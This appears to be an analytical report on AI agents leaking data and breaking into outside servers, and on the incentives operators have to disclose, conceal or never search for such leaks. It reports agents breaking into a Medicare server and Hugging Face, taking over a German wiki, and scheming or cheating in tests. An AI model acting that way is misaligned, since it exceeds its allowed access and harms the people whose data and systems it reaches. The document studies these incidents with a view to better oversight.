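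The other is that its own evidence may be disappearing. Suppose an agency keeps its server logs for 60 days, so that the entries for 19 June last until 18 August. A warning within 72 hours of 12 August would have arrived at least three days before those entries were deleted, while a warning on 10 September would have come more than three weeks too late. The agency would then have had to rely on OpenAI's description of what the agent did, with no records of its own to check it against.

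So an operator often can't produce a full account alone. For example, only the data holder can check whether another intruder had used the same flaw. OpenAI didn't know that its agents were behind the Hugging Face attack until it had compared its findings with the victim's. An operator that waits for a full account before contacting the data holder therefore delays some of the work needed to produce it.

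The Australian emails show that early notice achieves little if nobody acts on it. Services Australia took 12 days to contact OpenAI for details. The agency should have had a faster way to handle a report of a live flaw in a health system, but OpenAI also chose a slow route. Its agent had broken into a government server, and a company of its size could also have telephoned Australia's cybersecurity agency.

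It is probably best to send a short private warning within a day or two, followed by a fuller report. The warning needs to identify the server, the time, the method and anything the agent is known to have copied or changed, and should name someone who will answer questions. The cause and the final scale can wait for the fuller report. Anthropic did roughly this, notifying the organisations three days after it found the incidents, while its analysis was still under way.

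The public can be told a little later, especially if the flaw is still open. Australia's government announced the breach two weeks after receiving OpenAI's email, and some of its staff feared that OpenAI would announce it first. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI published its preliminary findings within a day of making the connection, but critics wanted more. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that OpenAI had promised a technical report after its review but had given no date. OpenAI published the report about a month later. Most of the critics' questions, such as how the agents had justified their behaviour to themselves, were not urgent for Hugging Face's security team.

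### A small and unusual sample

Google and Meta have also disclosed break-ins by their models. When Anthropic published its findings, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler said that two disclosures in nine days proved the risk was real but did not establish an industry pattern. Later disclosures have made a pattern among leading AI companies more plausible, but these companies are unlike most organisations that run agents.

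They were testing powerful models with some safeguards switched off. They also had large security teams and stored traces of vast numbers of runs, which they could search with their own models. A typical company might take much longer to find a leak, or might have deleted the evidence by the time it looked. But its agents would probably be less likely to break into a stranger's server. They may more often email customer records to the wrong person, a kind of leak that none of these cases involved.

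Of the four data holders known to have either noticed or missed a break-in, only Hugging Face noticed. Four cases are too few to estimate how often victims notice. Even if they were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 80%. They are not a random sample, because each became known only after someone detected the incident and chose to disclose it.

Still, a single case can support some conclusions. The Medicare case shows that an agent can break into a government system without the agency noticing for almost three months, even though the operator has a trace of the run. A well-equipped data holder can detect such an attack without the operator's help, as the Hugging Face case shows.

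The delays in the table are harder to generalise from, and they probably make discovery look faster than it is. All three incidents happened in 2026, and the table only includes those found by December, so none could have taken more than a few months to discover. A break-in from the same summer that nobody discovers until 2028 would be missing from the table.

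## Whether silence pays

OpenAI and Anthropic may not have thought to search their old traces before the Hugging Face attack became news. But an operator can also have a financial reason not to look, or to keep quiet about what it finds.

### Whether to tell, and whether to look

Suppose an operator knows that its agent emailed customer records to a stranger. Disclosing the leak will cost $10,000 in letters, lawyers and lost business. If the operator keeps quiet and an outsider exposes the leak, the cost will be $40,000, because the fines and the loss of trust will be larger. If p is the chance that an outsider exposes the leak, silence costs $40,000 × p on average, so disclosure is cheaper when p is above 10/40, or 25%.

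Silence costs the operator less than disclosure, on average, when the probability of being found out is lower than the cost of disclosure divided by the cost of being found out. Silence may still be illegal, and it leaves the customers unable to protect themselves.

The chance that outsiders will discover an agent leak is probably well below 25% in many cases. At an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October 2026, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the Medicare break-in "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

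An operator can only disclose or hide a leak it knows about, so it first has to decide whether to search. Suppose there is a 30% chance that its old traces contain a leak, a search costs 2 and always finds it, and outsiders discover 10% of leaks. If outsiders expose a leak the operator didn't know about, it pays 20 instead of 40, because it was careless but not dishonest. On average, its options cost:

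- don't search: 0.3 × 0.1 × 20 = 0.6
- search, and keep quiet about any leak: 2 + 0.3 × 0.1 × 40 = 3.2
- search, and disclose any leak: 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 5

Not searching for leaks is by far the cheapest option for an operator, even if the search itself were free, because finding a leak starts legal deadlines and means the operator can no longer plead ignorance. An honest operator, which would always disclose a leak it found, has even more to lose from searching than a dishonest one.

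These figures leave out the best reason to search for a leak, which is to stop it and fix its cause. That is worth a lot to an operator whose own secrets are leaking, but it may be worth much less when the data belongs to somebody else.

### When silence looks like bad news

An operator might still disclose a leak if customers and investors treated silence as a bad sign. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed in 1981 how this can force companies to reveal almost everything.

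Suppose four software vendors have each had a leak, with damage of 5, 20, 30 and 40. Investors know that each vendor had a leak and knows its own damage, but they can't tell which vendor had which amount. If all four stay silent, investors mark each of them down by the average, about 24. The vendors with damage of 5 and 20 would be marked down less if they disclosed, so they do. Investors then mark the other two down by 35, so the vendor with damage of 30 discloses too. Investors can then infer that the last vendor's damage was 40, even if it stays silent.

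Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that the argument fails if investors can't tell whether a silent company knows anything. With six more vendors that know of no leak but can't prove it, the average expected damage is only 9.5 if all ten are silent. The vendor with damage of 5 still discloses, and investors mark down each of the other nine by 10. Disclosure would cost the vendors with damage of 20, 30 and 40 more than that, so they now prefer silence, and only the mildest leak becomes public.

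Because logging is poor, most agent leaks fit the situation Dye described. An operator with patchy records may not know whether its agents have leaked anything, so outsiders can't infer much from its silence. Microsoft's Copilot, for example, opened files without recording that it had, so even a customer that searched its logs carefully could have missed them.

Companies can also have good reasons not to keep records. At the Australian inquiry, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no unauthorised contact with Australian government systems. But he couldn't say what customers had done with its models, citing the company's "zero data retention" policy, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Jason Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), which draws on a Guardian report. Customers want that policy because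 it protects their privacy, but it also means the model provider can't search those runs for leaks.

An operator that wants people to trust its silence could publish which traces it searches and how often, and let an outsider verify this. Customers would then know that the operator would probably have noticed a leak, so they could treat its silence as some evidence that none had happened.

### Hidden attacks and share prices

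Amir, Levi and Livne (2018) tested Dye's prediction on ordinary cyberattacks in *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?* They collected 276 attacks on 156 companies listed on US stock markets between 2010 and 2015. In 143 cases, the company disclosed the attack before an outsider discovered it, or at the same time. In 47, the company had known for at least two days and said nothing until an outsider revealed it. In the other 86, the company either called the attack immaterial or ignored the reports.

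| | Disclosed by the company | Hidden, then exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 143 | 47 |
| Share price within three days, relative to the market | −0.33% | −1.47% |
| Share price within a month, relative to the market | −0.72% | −3.56% |
| Severity, from 0 to 10 | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| Financial analysts following the company | 14 | 10 |

The attacks that companies hid were slightly more severe on average, as Dye's theory predicts, but the difference could be due to chance. Companies also seem to have hidden attacks more often when fewer analysts followed them.

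The larger fall in share price is harder to interpret because it combines the damage from the attack with investors' reaction to the concealment. When Amir and colleagues counted only attacks that companies had hidden for at least two weeks, the fall over a month was larger still, at 4.83%. Investors may have punished the longer delay, or companies may have hidden the worst attacks the longest.

The 3.56% fall in share price applies only to companies that outsiders exposed, so it doesn't show that silence costs five times as much as disclosure. Companies that hid an attack successfully aren't in the sample, and their share prices presumably didn't fall. If outsiders expose one hidden attack in five, the average cost of silence is a fifth of 3.56%, or 0.71%, almost the same as the 0.72% cost of disclosure. On these figures, silence is cheaper whenever the chance of exposure is below about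 20%. The real threshold is probably higher, because companies with severe attacks would have lost more than 0.72% by disclosing them.

Amir and colleagues estimate a different threshold. They calculate that managers disclose an attack once investors already think there is a 40% chance that one has happened. They use share-price falls to estimate the two quantities in Dye's model, which are the damage that managers hide and the worst damage they are willing to disclose. For the first, they use the average fall after a hidden attack is exposed, 3.56%. The second isn't directly visible, so they assume that disclosed losses are spread evenly between zero and that limit. The limit is then twice the average disclosed loss of 0.72%, or 1.44%, which is about 40% of 3.56%.

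This estimate is rough because the 0.72% fall after disclosure isn't statistically distinguishable from zero, and real losses may not be spread evenly. Dye's model also assumes that investors never find out what a manager has hidden, but the 47 hidden attacks are in the data only because someone discovered them.

The most likely motive for hiding an attack is fear of lawsuits. *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (2018), a CLS Blue Sky Blog post in which the researchers summarize their work, says lawsuits follow disclosure "almost automatically". That may be true of large breaches at listed companies, but *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) cites research showing that the vast majority of cyber incidents never lead to a lawsuit. Companies may therefore overestimate what disclosure would cost them.

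Managers can also profit personally from a delay by selling shares before the bad news comes out. In a later study, Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found significant insider trading before hidden attacks became public. Managers were less likely to trade this way where state law clearly required them to report the attack than where they had discretion. This is some evidence that a clear duty to report works better than one that depends on a manager's judgement of what is important.

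### Who pays for the silence

A leak a company keeps quiet about may harm its customers more than the company. A customer who hears that a thief has their bank details can cancel a card or freeze their credit record. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) tried to measure how much this helps in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*

American states adopted breach-notification laws at different times, and 45 had one by the end of 2009. In the manuscript version of their study, Romanosky and colleagues counted the identity thefts that victims in each state reported to the Federal Trade Commission in every half-year from 2002 to 2009, which gave 800 observations. They then compared the change in states that adopted a law with the change over the same period elsewhere, which removes lasting differences between states and nationwide trends. They found that the laws reduced identity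 theft caused by breaches by 5.7% on average.

The effect is small. Breaches caused at most about 30% of identity theft whose source was known, so a 5.7% reduction in breach-related theft is less than 2% of the total. An earlier version of the study, with data up to 2007, found a reduction of only about 2%, according to Schneier's *State Data Breach Notification Laws*. However, the study may underestimate the benefit if people who receive a notice are more likely to recognise and report a theft. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) called the question of whether these laws work "far from settled".

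During the study, Arizona and Arkansas capped civil penalties at $10,000, and Connecticut and Idaho at $25,000, although many states set no maximum. Under a $10,000 cap, a company could easily have spent more on postage and call-centre staff to notify people of a leak than it would have paid in fines for not notifying them.

The laws should also lead companies to improve their security, because a public breach harms their reputation, though this harm may not last. Romanosky and colleagues cite research from 2006 in which share prices fell by 0.6% on the day a company disclosed a privacy breach and then recovered.

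None of this research covers AI agents, and identity theft is a poor measure of the harm from many of their leaks. Someone whose diagnosis appears on a marketing agency's project board may be harmed even if nobody opens a bank account in their name.

### Investigations without a written report

Companies can also investigate a leak while writing down as little as possible. In American law, attorney-client privilege keeps communications between a company and its lawyers confidential. A related rule protects documents that the company or its consultants prepare because they expect a lawsuit. If a lawyer hires the technical investigators, the company can argue that both rules cover the investigators' findings.

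Schwarcz and colleagues held 69 interviews between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, investigators, insurers, regulators and others who deal with cyberattacks. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half routinely told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report less than 5% of the time, because it would have to list "all the screw ups".

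Several lawyers blamed two court decisions that had forced companies to hand over such reports, including a 2020 ruling against the bank Capital One. One lawyer said that about three-quarters of investigations produced a written report before the Capital One ruling, and at most a quarter did afterwards. Some courts still doubt whether legal privilege covers these reports, according to *Privilege Under Pressure*, a note to clients from the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

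The worst breaches are the least likely to produce a report. One lawyer wanted a full report only when nobody had stolen personal information that the company would have to disclose. Other lawyers avoided reports when the company's security had been very poor. The reports that do exist therefore make security look better than it is.

The interviews can't show how common these practices are among all lawyers, because the 69 people Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed weren't a random sample and didn't include companies' in-house lawyers. Still, the lawyers had no obvious reason to exaggerate a habit that makes them look bad.

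Legal privilege generally protects communications and analysis but not the underlying facts. It should therefore matter less for leaks by agents in one respect, since a court could probably still demand the trace that an agent's software recorded during ordinary work. But a trace may contain millions of tool calls, so the most useful document is a short account of which ones sent data out. If nobody writes that account, a regulator or customer would have to repeat the whole search. The company's own engineers may not learn the cause either, because lawyers often limit who sees the findings.

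### The Uber conviction

Concealment can also end in a criminal conviction, as it did for Joseph Sullivan, Uber's former chief security officer. In 2016, while the FTC was investigating Uber, hackers stole the personal details of 57 million customers and 600,000 drivers. Sullivan arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 through a program meant for researchers who report security flaws. In return, they had to sign an agreement stating that they had taken no data, as Security Boulevard's *Former Uber CISO’s Conviction Affirmed by Trial Court* (2023) describes.

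A jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's proceeding and of misprision, which is concealing a felony someone else committed. The judge gave him three years' probation, according to The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*.

Sullivan argued on appeal that if the obstruction charge relied on his withholding information, prosecutors had to prove that he had a duty to disclose it. Bloomberg Law's *Uber's Ex-Security Officer Can't Shake Obstruction Conviction* (2025) reports that the Ninth Circuit rejected his challenges. The court upheld the conviction in March 2025 and declined to rehear the case in November, according to its amended opinion in *USA v. Sullivan* (2025). MLex's *Former Uber security officer denied US high court review of conviction* (2026) reports that the US Supreme Court refused to hear the case on 29 June 2026, which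 ended his appeals.

Sullivan's case changes the calculation for the person deciding whether to report a leak. Shareholders bear most of a company's fine, but Sullivan himself received the criminal record. A security chief who would take a 10% risk with the company's money may be much less willing to take it with their own career.

Sullivan's conviction is a weaker deterrent to silence about most agent leaks, however. The jury convicted him of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a felony, not simply of missing a notification deadline. Most operators aren't under federal investigation when their agent makes a mistake, and if the agent emailed the wrong person by accident, there may be no felony to conceal. An operator that never searched its traces would face even less risk, because it would know of no leak to hide from investigators.

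### Lawsuits, contracts and late notice

Lawsuits can penalize operators for disclosing an incident as well as for staying silent about it. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. That allegation concerns how OpenAI ran its agents, so prompt disclosure would not necessarily have prevented the suit. The state's lawyers will probably also look for evidence in OpenAI's own detailed reports on the incident. Other operators may respond by taking more care with their agents or by publishing less about them.

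OpenAI could not have kept that attack secret for long, because Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and was investigating it. A company whose leak nobody else has noticed can therefore learn little from the suit.

Schwarcz and colleagues found that some contracts require a company to tell its business partners about a breach within a fixed time. Lawyers often meet this requirement with a short spoken update, so the partner gets a warning but no document to pass on. Customers can also punish a supplier that didn't know about a leak. OpenRouter dropped three providers after the Dragos canary study. For a small supplier, losing a customer like that could cost more than any fine.

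OpenAI waited four weeks to tell the Australian government about the Medicare break-in, and its experience shows how late notice can damage a company's reputation. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that Kwon flew in from the United States and began his evidence with an apology. He said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". The committee's chair called the incident "utterly unacceptable", and the government is considering whether it broke Australian law. Orr told the same committee that Anthropic would have given notice "within a matter of days or sooner".

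Anger about the delay is hard to separate from anger about the break-in. If Kwon was right that nobody else might have discovered the break-in, OpenAI could perhaps have avoided the apology and the hearing by staying silent, and another company could draw that conclusion. If the public treats a late but voluntary disclosure as harshly as a cover-up, disclosing late harms a company as much as being found out, so the company has an incentive to disclose only when discovery is certain.

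OpenAI may have had other reasons to disclose incidents involving its agents. By October it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about them. Many of its staff must therefore have known, and any one of them could have made the incidents public by talking to a journalist.

### What it costs to look back

OpenAI says it spends more than $500,000 a day reviewing past agent activity. Information Age attributes the figure to a company statement in the week before the Australian hearing, so it isn't sworn evidence. According to the same statement, the company's models are helping to review about 50 petabytes of data, using around 7,000 graphics processors. Pearlman reports that the review goes back to November 2025.

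A cost of $500,000 a day for 7,000 processors works out to about $71 per processor, or $3 an hour, which is a plausible price for renting a high-end chip. The figure therefore probably covers mostly computing and leaves out much of the cost of staff, lawyers and any later claims.

For an ordinary operator, the computing cost should be much smaller. If OpenAI's review took 100 days at $500,000 a day, it would cost $50 million, or about $1 per gigabyte. At that rate, searching Elastic's 13 million tool-call events, an estimated seven gigabytes, would cost about $7. Even if Elastic's real entries were a hundred times larger, the search would cost about $700.

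The comparison is rough, since OpenAI may have searched some data more thoroughly than the rest. But it suggests that computing costs are not a good excuse for most companies. Having people check the alerts and responding to any real leak would cost them far more.

### Safe harbours, penalties and duties to search

Lawmakers could make silence less attractive with a safe harbour for operators that disclose leaks, a penalty for those that conceal them, or a duty to search for them. The table applies each remedy to the invented figures from the start. The safe harbour cuts the cost of disclosure from 10 to 3, the penalty raises the cost of being caught concealing a leak from 40 to 120, and the search duty adds an expected fine of 6 for operators that don't search.

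| Remedy | Don't search | Search and stay silent | Search and tell | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 3.2 | 5.0 | Don't search |
| Safe harbour | 0.6 | 3.2 | 2.9 | Don't search |
| Penalty for concealment | 0.6 | 5.6 | 5.0 | Don't search |
| Duty to search | 6.6 | 3.2 | 5.0 | Search and stay silent |
| Duty to search, with safe harbour | 6.6 | 3.2 | 2.9 | Search and tell |
| Duty to search, with penalty | 6.6 | 5.6 | 5.0 | Search and tell |

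With these figures, neither a safe harbour nor a heavier penalty works alone, because both affect only operators that have already looked for leaks. A duty to search doesn't work alone either, because the operator finds the leak and then hides it. Other figures would give other results, but a rule that applies only to known leaks will always give operators some reason not to look for them.

A safe harbour protects a company from some of the consequences if it reports promptly. It should cover the report without excusing the leak, or companies would have less reason to prevent leaks. Schwarcz and colleagues propose something similar, in which documents from the response to a breach would be confidential whether or not a lawyer was involved, and in return the company would have to publish specific technical facts about what happened. CIRCIA, the 2022 US law on incidents at critical infrastructure,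 offers a narrower protection that lets a company report an incident to the government without losing privilege over the information.

The confidentiality shouldn't extend to records from before the breach. Schwarcz and colleagues warn that a broader privilege could let companies hide routine logs by having security consultants help produce them. Companies might then be able to hide an AI agent's trace in the same way.

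Penalties for late notice are simple to write into law, but they have to be large enough to influence a company's decision to report. California's AI law allows a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to report a critical safety incident, about what OpenAI spends on two days of its review. If the fine is fixed, a company that has missed the deadline has little more to lose by staying silent. A penalty that grows with each day of delay would still give it a reason to report.

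The payment-card industry already has something like a duty to search. When a breach involves card data, the industry's rules require a certified investigator to examine it and share the findings with the industry's standards council. This duty comes from contracts, so large customers or insurers could also demand regular trace searches from operators by contract, without waiting for legislation. However, the card rules apply only after someone suspects a breach, while a duty for AI agents would need to apply on a schedule.

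Operators required to search for leaks could search too poorly to find any, or keep fewer logs so that there was less to search. Regulators could address the first problem by requiring operators to plant test leaks and report how many their searches found. To address the second, regulators would need to set a minimum period for keeping logs, and privacy law would limit how long that could be. A small firm with one AI office assistant might reasonably search a sample of the assistant's outgoing messages every month, while a company running millions of agents should search all of their outgoing messages.

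OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that they would welcome compulsory reporting. They have little to lose from it, since they already search their traces on a large scale and have disclosed what they found, and the rule would make their rivals disclose too. A duty that also required searching would add less to their costs than to those of an operator that has never examined its logs.

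## How many cases incident databases miss

If operators had to search their traces, they would find more leaks, but nobody can say how many more, because the number of leaks AI agents cause now is unknown. Public collections of AI incidents are useful for finding and comparing cases, but their totals are a poor guide to the number of leaks. One entry may cover hundreds of affected companies, a single break-in may appear in eight entries, and most leaks probably never get into any collection.

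### The main collections and their rules

Anyone can suggest a case for the AI Incident Database (AIID), and editors write the entries. Its incident numbers had reached 1846 by late November 2026, according to the AIID's *AI agent system developers*. The database probably contains slightly fewer incidents than that, because editors retire a number when two entries turn out to describe the same event.

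*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) limits incidents to specific events that caused harm or nearly did, where the harm probably would not have happened in the same way without the AI system. A near miss counts only if something outside the system prevented the harm, such as a bank employee who stops a transfer to a fraudster. The event also needs a public source, which can be a news article, a court filing or a company's own announcement. But readers can submit variants, which closely resemble an incident already in the database, without a published source, according to *Incident 1604*, the database's entry for the Hugging Face break-in.

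The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, relies on software to find AI incidents in news reports. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. Language models sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated stories, then summarise each incident and hazard. As of September 2025, the OECD was still developing a way for people to submit cases directly.

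About 1,000 events a day go into this process. The OECD puts the daily output at around 10 entries in one place and 30 in another. At those rates, the monitor would take between two and six months to add as many entries as the AIID has in total.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify the AIID's incidents by type of risk and severity. It doesn't collect its own cases, so any leak missing from the AIID is missing there too. AIAAIC, an independent repository started in 2019, covers controversies about AI and algorithms as well as incidents. The public can suggest cases, but the entries are based on published material.

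Only MITRE's AI Incident Sharing focuses on confidential reports. MITRE, the US non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, launched it in October 2024. An organisation can describe an attack on its AI system, and MITRE shares an anonymised version with other participants. A company that fears bad publicity might use it, but outsiders can't easily count the reports.

### One entry or eight

The AIID has one entry for the Hugging Face break-in, with 12 reports attached. The OECD has at least eight entries for it, dated from 20 July 2026 (*Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure*) to 6 September 2026 (*OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki*).

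The OECD's method makes such duplicates likely. Its software adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later ones may become a separate event. News of this attack came out over two months, as OpenAI admitted its role and then disclosed more of what its agents had done. A language model is meant to catch repeats by comparing each new summary with the ten most similar ones, but it evidently missed the repeats in this case.

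Some of the summaries also contain errors. OECD's *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026) dates the break-in to 22 July, eleven days after the agents first got into Hugging Face's live service. OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) includes the claim that "no agents left OpenAI's network", although the entry is about agents that broke into other companies. The September entry combines the attack with the takeover of a German programming wiki, which the AIID lists separately.

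The AIID has the opposite tendency and often puts many events into one entry:

| Case | AIID entries | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | 1 | One attack, which also reached other services |
| Screenshots on GitHub | 1 | Over 13,000 images from hundreds of organisations |
| ChatGPT users' images posted on outside sites | 1 | 53 postings by OpenAI's agents |
| Break-ins using Cairn, an AI hacking tool | 1 | More than 100 company websites |
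| Google's security tests | 1 | Break-ins at three companies |
| Anthropic's security tests | 3 | Break-ins at three companies |

These eight entries cover more than 400 organisations, assuming few appear twice. The last two rows are the hardest to reconcile, because Google and Anthropic each disclosed break-ins at three companies, but Anthropic has three entries and Google has one. The difference may be justified, since Anthropic described three separate chains of events in detail, while the Google entry rests on a single report. But a chart of entries by developer would make Anthropic's tests look three times as bad as Google's.

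Atherton and McGregor allow editors to create an entry for a campaign and separate entries for parts that are useful to look up on their own, but tell them not to create one for every image or victim. These rules are sensible for a reference work, but they make entries an inconsistent unit of measurement.

The OECD database also has some very broad entries. One covers GitGuardian's count of nearly 29 million secrets exposed on GitHub in 2025, which the OECD says is 34% more than the previous year. Another, listed in October 2026, covers break-ins by AI agents at several Indian organisations, which India's cybersecurity agency had detected. The AIID appears to have grouped these break-ins into one entry too. Anyone comparing agent leaks across years would therefore have to choose a unit, such as affected organisations, and recount the cases by hand.

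### Five filters between a leak and an entry

Before a leak appears in a collection, somebody has to notice it, trace it to an AI agent and disclose it. If the collection relies on the press, a journalist then has to report the leak. Finally, an editor or a program has to enter it.

The screenshot leak was noticed only because an outside company went looking. Glow reports that no security team had caught it. Heaton (2026) explains in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself* that the developers saw a tidy result and moved on. They had the pictures they wanted, so they had no reason to check where the agent had stored them.

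An organisation can also notice a leak without realising that an agent caused it. If an agent uses an employee's account to publish a customer list, the company may record the leak as the employee's mistake. Spain's first reported attack by an agent is in the AI Incident Database (AIID) because the organisation recognised that an agent was involved and the regulator published a post about it.

Companies may then keep quiet, often because disclosure would hurt them more than silence. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said nothing for weeks about its agents' takeover of the wiki. According to the OECD, the agents had left more than 18,000 messages on a public website, so outsiders could find evidence of the incident, whereas an email to one stranger leaves no public evidence.

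Most disclosed leaks probably get little or no press coverage. Spain's data protection agency alone receives thousands of breach notifications a year, and few newspapers would report even a tenth of them. In one analysis, the AI Incident Database acknowledges the "centrality, and imperfection" of journalism as a source for incidents.

Press coverage can also distort trends. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD paper, sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes and tracks how each theme's share of coverage changes. The shares add up to 100%, so leaks could become more common while their share falls because coverage of deepfakes grows faster.

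Database editors may leave out leaks that really happened. Under the rules of the AI Incident Database (AIID), a study that reports a total without identifying individual events is normally classed as an "issue" rather than an incident. A survey that found 10,000 leaks but identified none of them individually might therefore add nothing to the incident count.

The table shows how many of 1,000 leaks by AI agents and 1,000 crashes of driverless cars remain after each filter. All the rates are invented, and each applies only to the cases that passed the previous filter.

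| Filter | Leaks that pass | Leaks left | Crashes that pass | Crashes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed | 30% | 300 | 100% | 1,000 |
| Traced to the AI | 50% | 150 | 100% | 1,000 |
| Disclosed | 20% | 30 | 90% | 900 |
| Reported in the press | 20% | 6 | 20% | 180 |
| Entered | 50% | 3 | 50% | 90 |

Only 3 of the 1,000 leaks become entries, although no single filter removes more than 80% of the leaks that reach it. In the database, crashes would appear 30 times as common as leaks. The last two rates are the same for leaks and crashes, so the whole difference comes from how often each is noticed, traced and disclosed.

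Those three filters are likely to hide leaks more than most other harms, because a leak can do its damage without anyone in the victim's organisation seeing it. By contrast, a car crash leaves a damaged car in the street, usually with witnesses, and a political deepfake has to be seen by voters to have any effect, so some of them can complain.

The table also shows why a rising count is hard to interpret. If better monitoring raised the share of leaks that people notice from 30% to 60%, the number of entries would double to 6 with no change in how often agents leak data. Something like this may have happened in autumn 2026, when OpenAI was searching its old traces. The AI Incident Database has at least seven entries numbered between 1784 and 1804 about agents that OpenAI ran or probably ran, and the search may explain some of these entries.

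### Estimating what two lists have missed

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and putting them back. Later they catch more. If 30% of the second catch have marks, the first catch was probably about 30% of the fish in the lake. This method, called capture-recapture, can also estimate the total number of incidents from two lists.

Suppose operators find 40 leaks by searching their traces, outside researchers find 30 by searching public websites, and 12 leaks are on both lists. The researchers found 12 of the operators' 40 leaks, or 30%. If they also found 30% of all leaks, their own 30 must be 30% of the total, which is therefore 100. For lists of a and b cases with m in common, the estimated total is:

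N = a × b / m

With 40 leaks on one list, 30 on the other and 12 on both, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 12 = 100. Together the lists contain 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different leaks, so about 42 are missing from both. The estimate is rough because the overlap is only 12. By chance alone, the true total could plausibly be anywhere from about 65 to 130.

The formula also works only if the lists are independent, meaning that a leak on one list is no more likely than any other leak to be on the second. Lists that draw on the same news aren't independent. Suppose there are 250 leaks. Fifty involve famous companies and get wide coverage, and the other 200 each get a paragraph in the trade press. Two databases each list 60% of the famous cases and 10% of the obscure ones, and neither copies from the other.

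Each database then has 30 famous cases and 20 obscure ones, or 50 in total. The two share 60% × 60% × 50 = 18 famous cases and 10% × 10% × 200 = 2 obscure ones, or 20 in total. The estimate is 50 × 50 / 20 = 125, half the true number of 250. The famous cases create a large overlap, which makes both databases look more complete than they are.

Copying between databases makes the problem worse. All the MIT tracker's incidents come from the AIID, so m equals b, the number of cases in the tracker, and the formula gives N = a. A researcher who compared the two would therefore conclude that the AIID had missed nothing.

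The method also cannot count leaks that had no chance of getting onto either list. If agents had caused another 1,000 leaks that nobody noticed, both databases would still have 50 entries and the estimate would still be 125. An estimate based on two news databases is therefore best read as a rough minimum for newsworthy leaks.

Duplicate entries, by contrast, make the estimate too high. If 10 of the researchers' 30 entries repeated leaks already on their list, the researchers would have found only 20 leaks. With the same 12 leaks on both lists, the estimate would fall from 100 to 40 × 20 / 12, or about 67. Anyone comparing the AIID with the OECD's monitor would first have to merge duplicates, such as the eight entries for Hugging Face.

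A better pair of lists would come from different kinds of evidence, such as operators' traces and canaries planted by data holders. A leak could then be listed even if no journalist took an interest in it. The lists still wouldn't be fully independent, because a very large leak is easier to find by either method.

### Other counts and their gaps

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 incidents, all of them deliberate acts against a user's intentions, so it would exclude accidental leaks. Although METR had inside access to four AI companies, it attributes only two of the incidents to private reports from companies. Another 18 came from METR's own tests. The other 24, more than half, came from published documents, where outsiders could also have found them.

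Anthropic's reports on its own models supplied 21 of those 24, and an OpenAI blog post supplied the other three. This probably reflects how much Anthropic publishes, since the list would include no cases from a company that published none. METR also found more than 100 solutions in its tests that involved cheating but included only the most interesting, so 44 is not an estimate of how often agents misbehave.

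METR notes that none of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every incident. This is only mildly reassuring, because an incident is less likely to be listed if the agent erased the evidence. METR acknowledges that companies may have failed to notice or report much more severe incidents.

Some researchers look at what users post online. OraCore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* describes a study of more than 180,000 public transcripts from October 2025 to March 2026. The study found 698 credible cases related to scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims its user doesn't share. Such cases became 4.9 times as frequent over the period, while online discussion of scheming grew only 1.7-fold, so greater public interest probably doesn't explain the whole increase.

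This approach doesn't depend on journalists or a company's cooperation, but it only works if a user notices something odd and posts it. An employee whose agent has emailed out customer records is unlikely to publish the transcript. Posts also often lack the context needed to judge what happened, and the user may have provoked the behaviour.

Regulators' breach statistics include many cases that never become news, because the law requires organisations to report them. Spain's 4,494 notifications in one year are more than twice the AIID's total for every kind of AI incident worldwide. If agents were involved in 1% of those breaches, Spain alone would have had about 45 cases, but its regulator announced only one. The 1% is a guess, and will remain one until regulators ask about AI agents on their notification forms. Even then, the statistics would leave out leaks of business secrets and any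 leak that nobody noticed.

Surveys can cover leaks that organisations never made public. But companies that sell security products pay for many of these surveys and benefit from alarming results. Companies that have had a leak may also be more likely to reply, because the subject interests them. Suppose 100 of 1,000 companies have had an agent leak, and 30% of them reply, but only 10% of the other 900 do. The survey gets 30 replies from companies with a leak and 90 from the rest, so the measured rate is 25% when the true rate is 10%.

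The wording of a survey question can also inflate the result. Companies asked about "security incidents involving AI agents" may count blocked attacks and agents that read a file they didn't need. But a company that has never searched its traces may report no leaks because it doesn't know of any. The survey's sponsor should publish the questions and the response rate so that readers can judge whether the result is more likely to be too high or too low.

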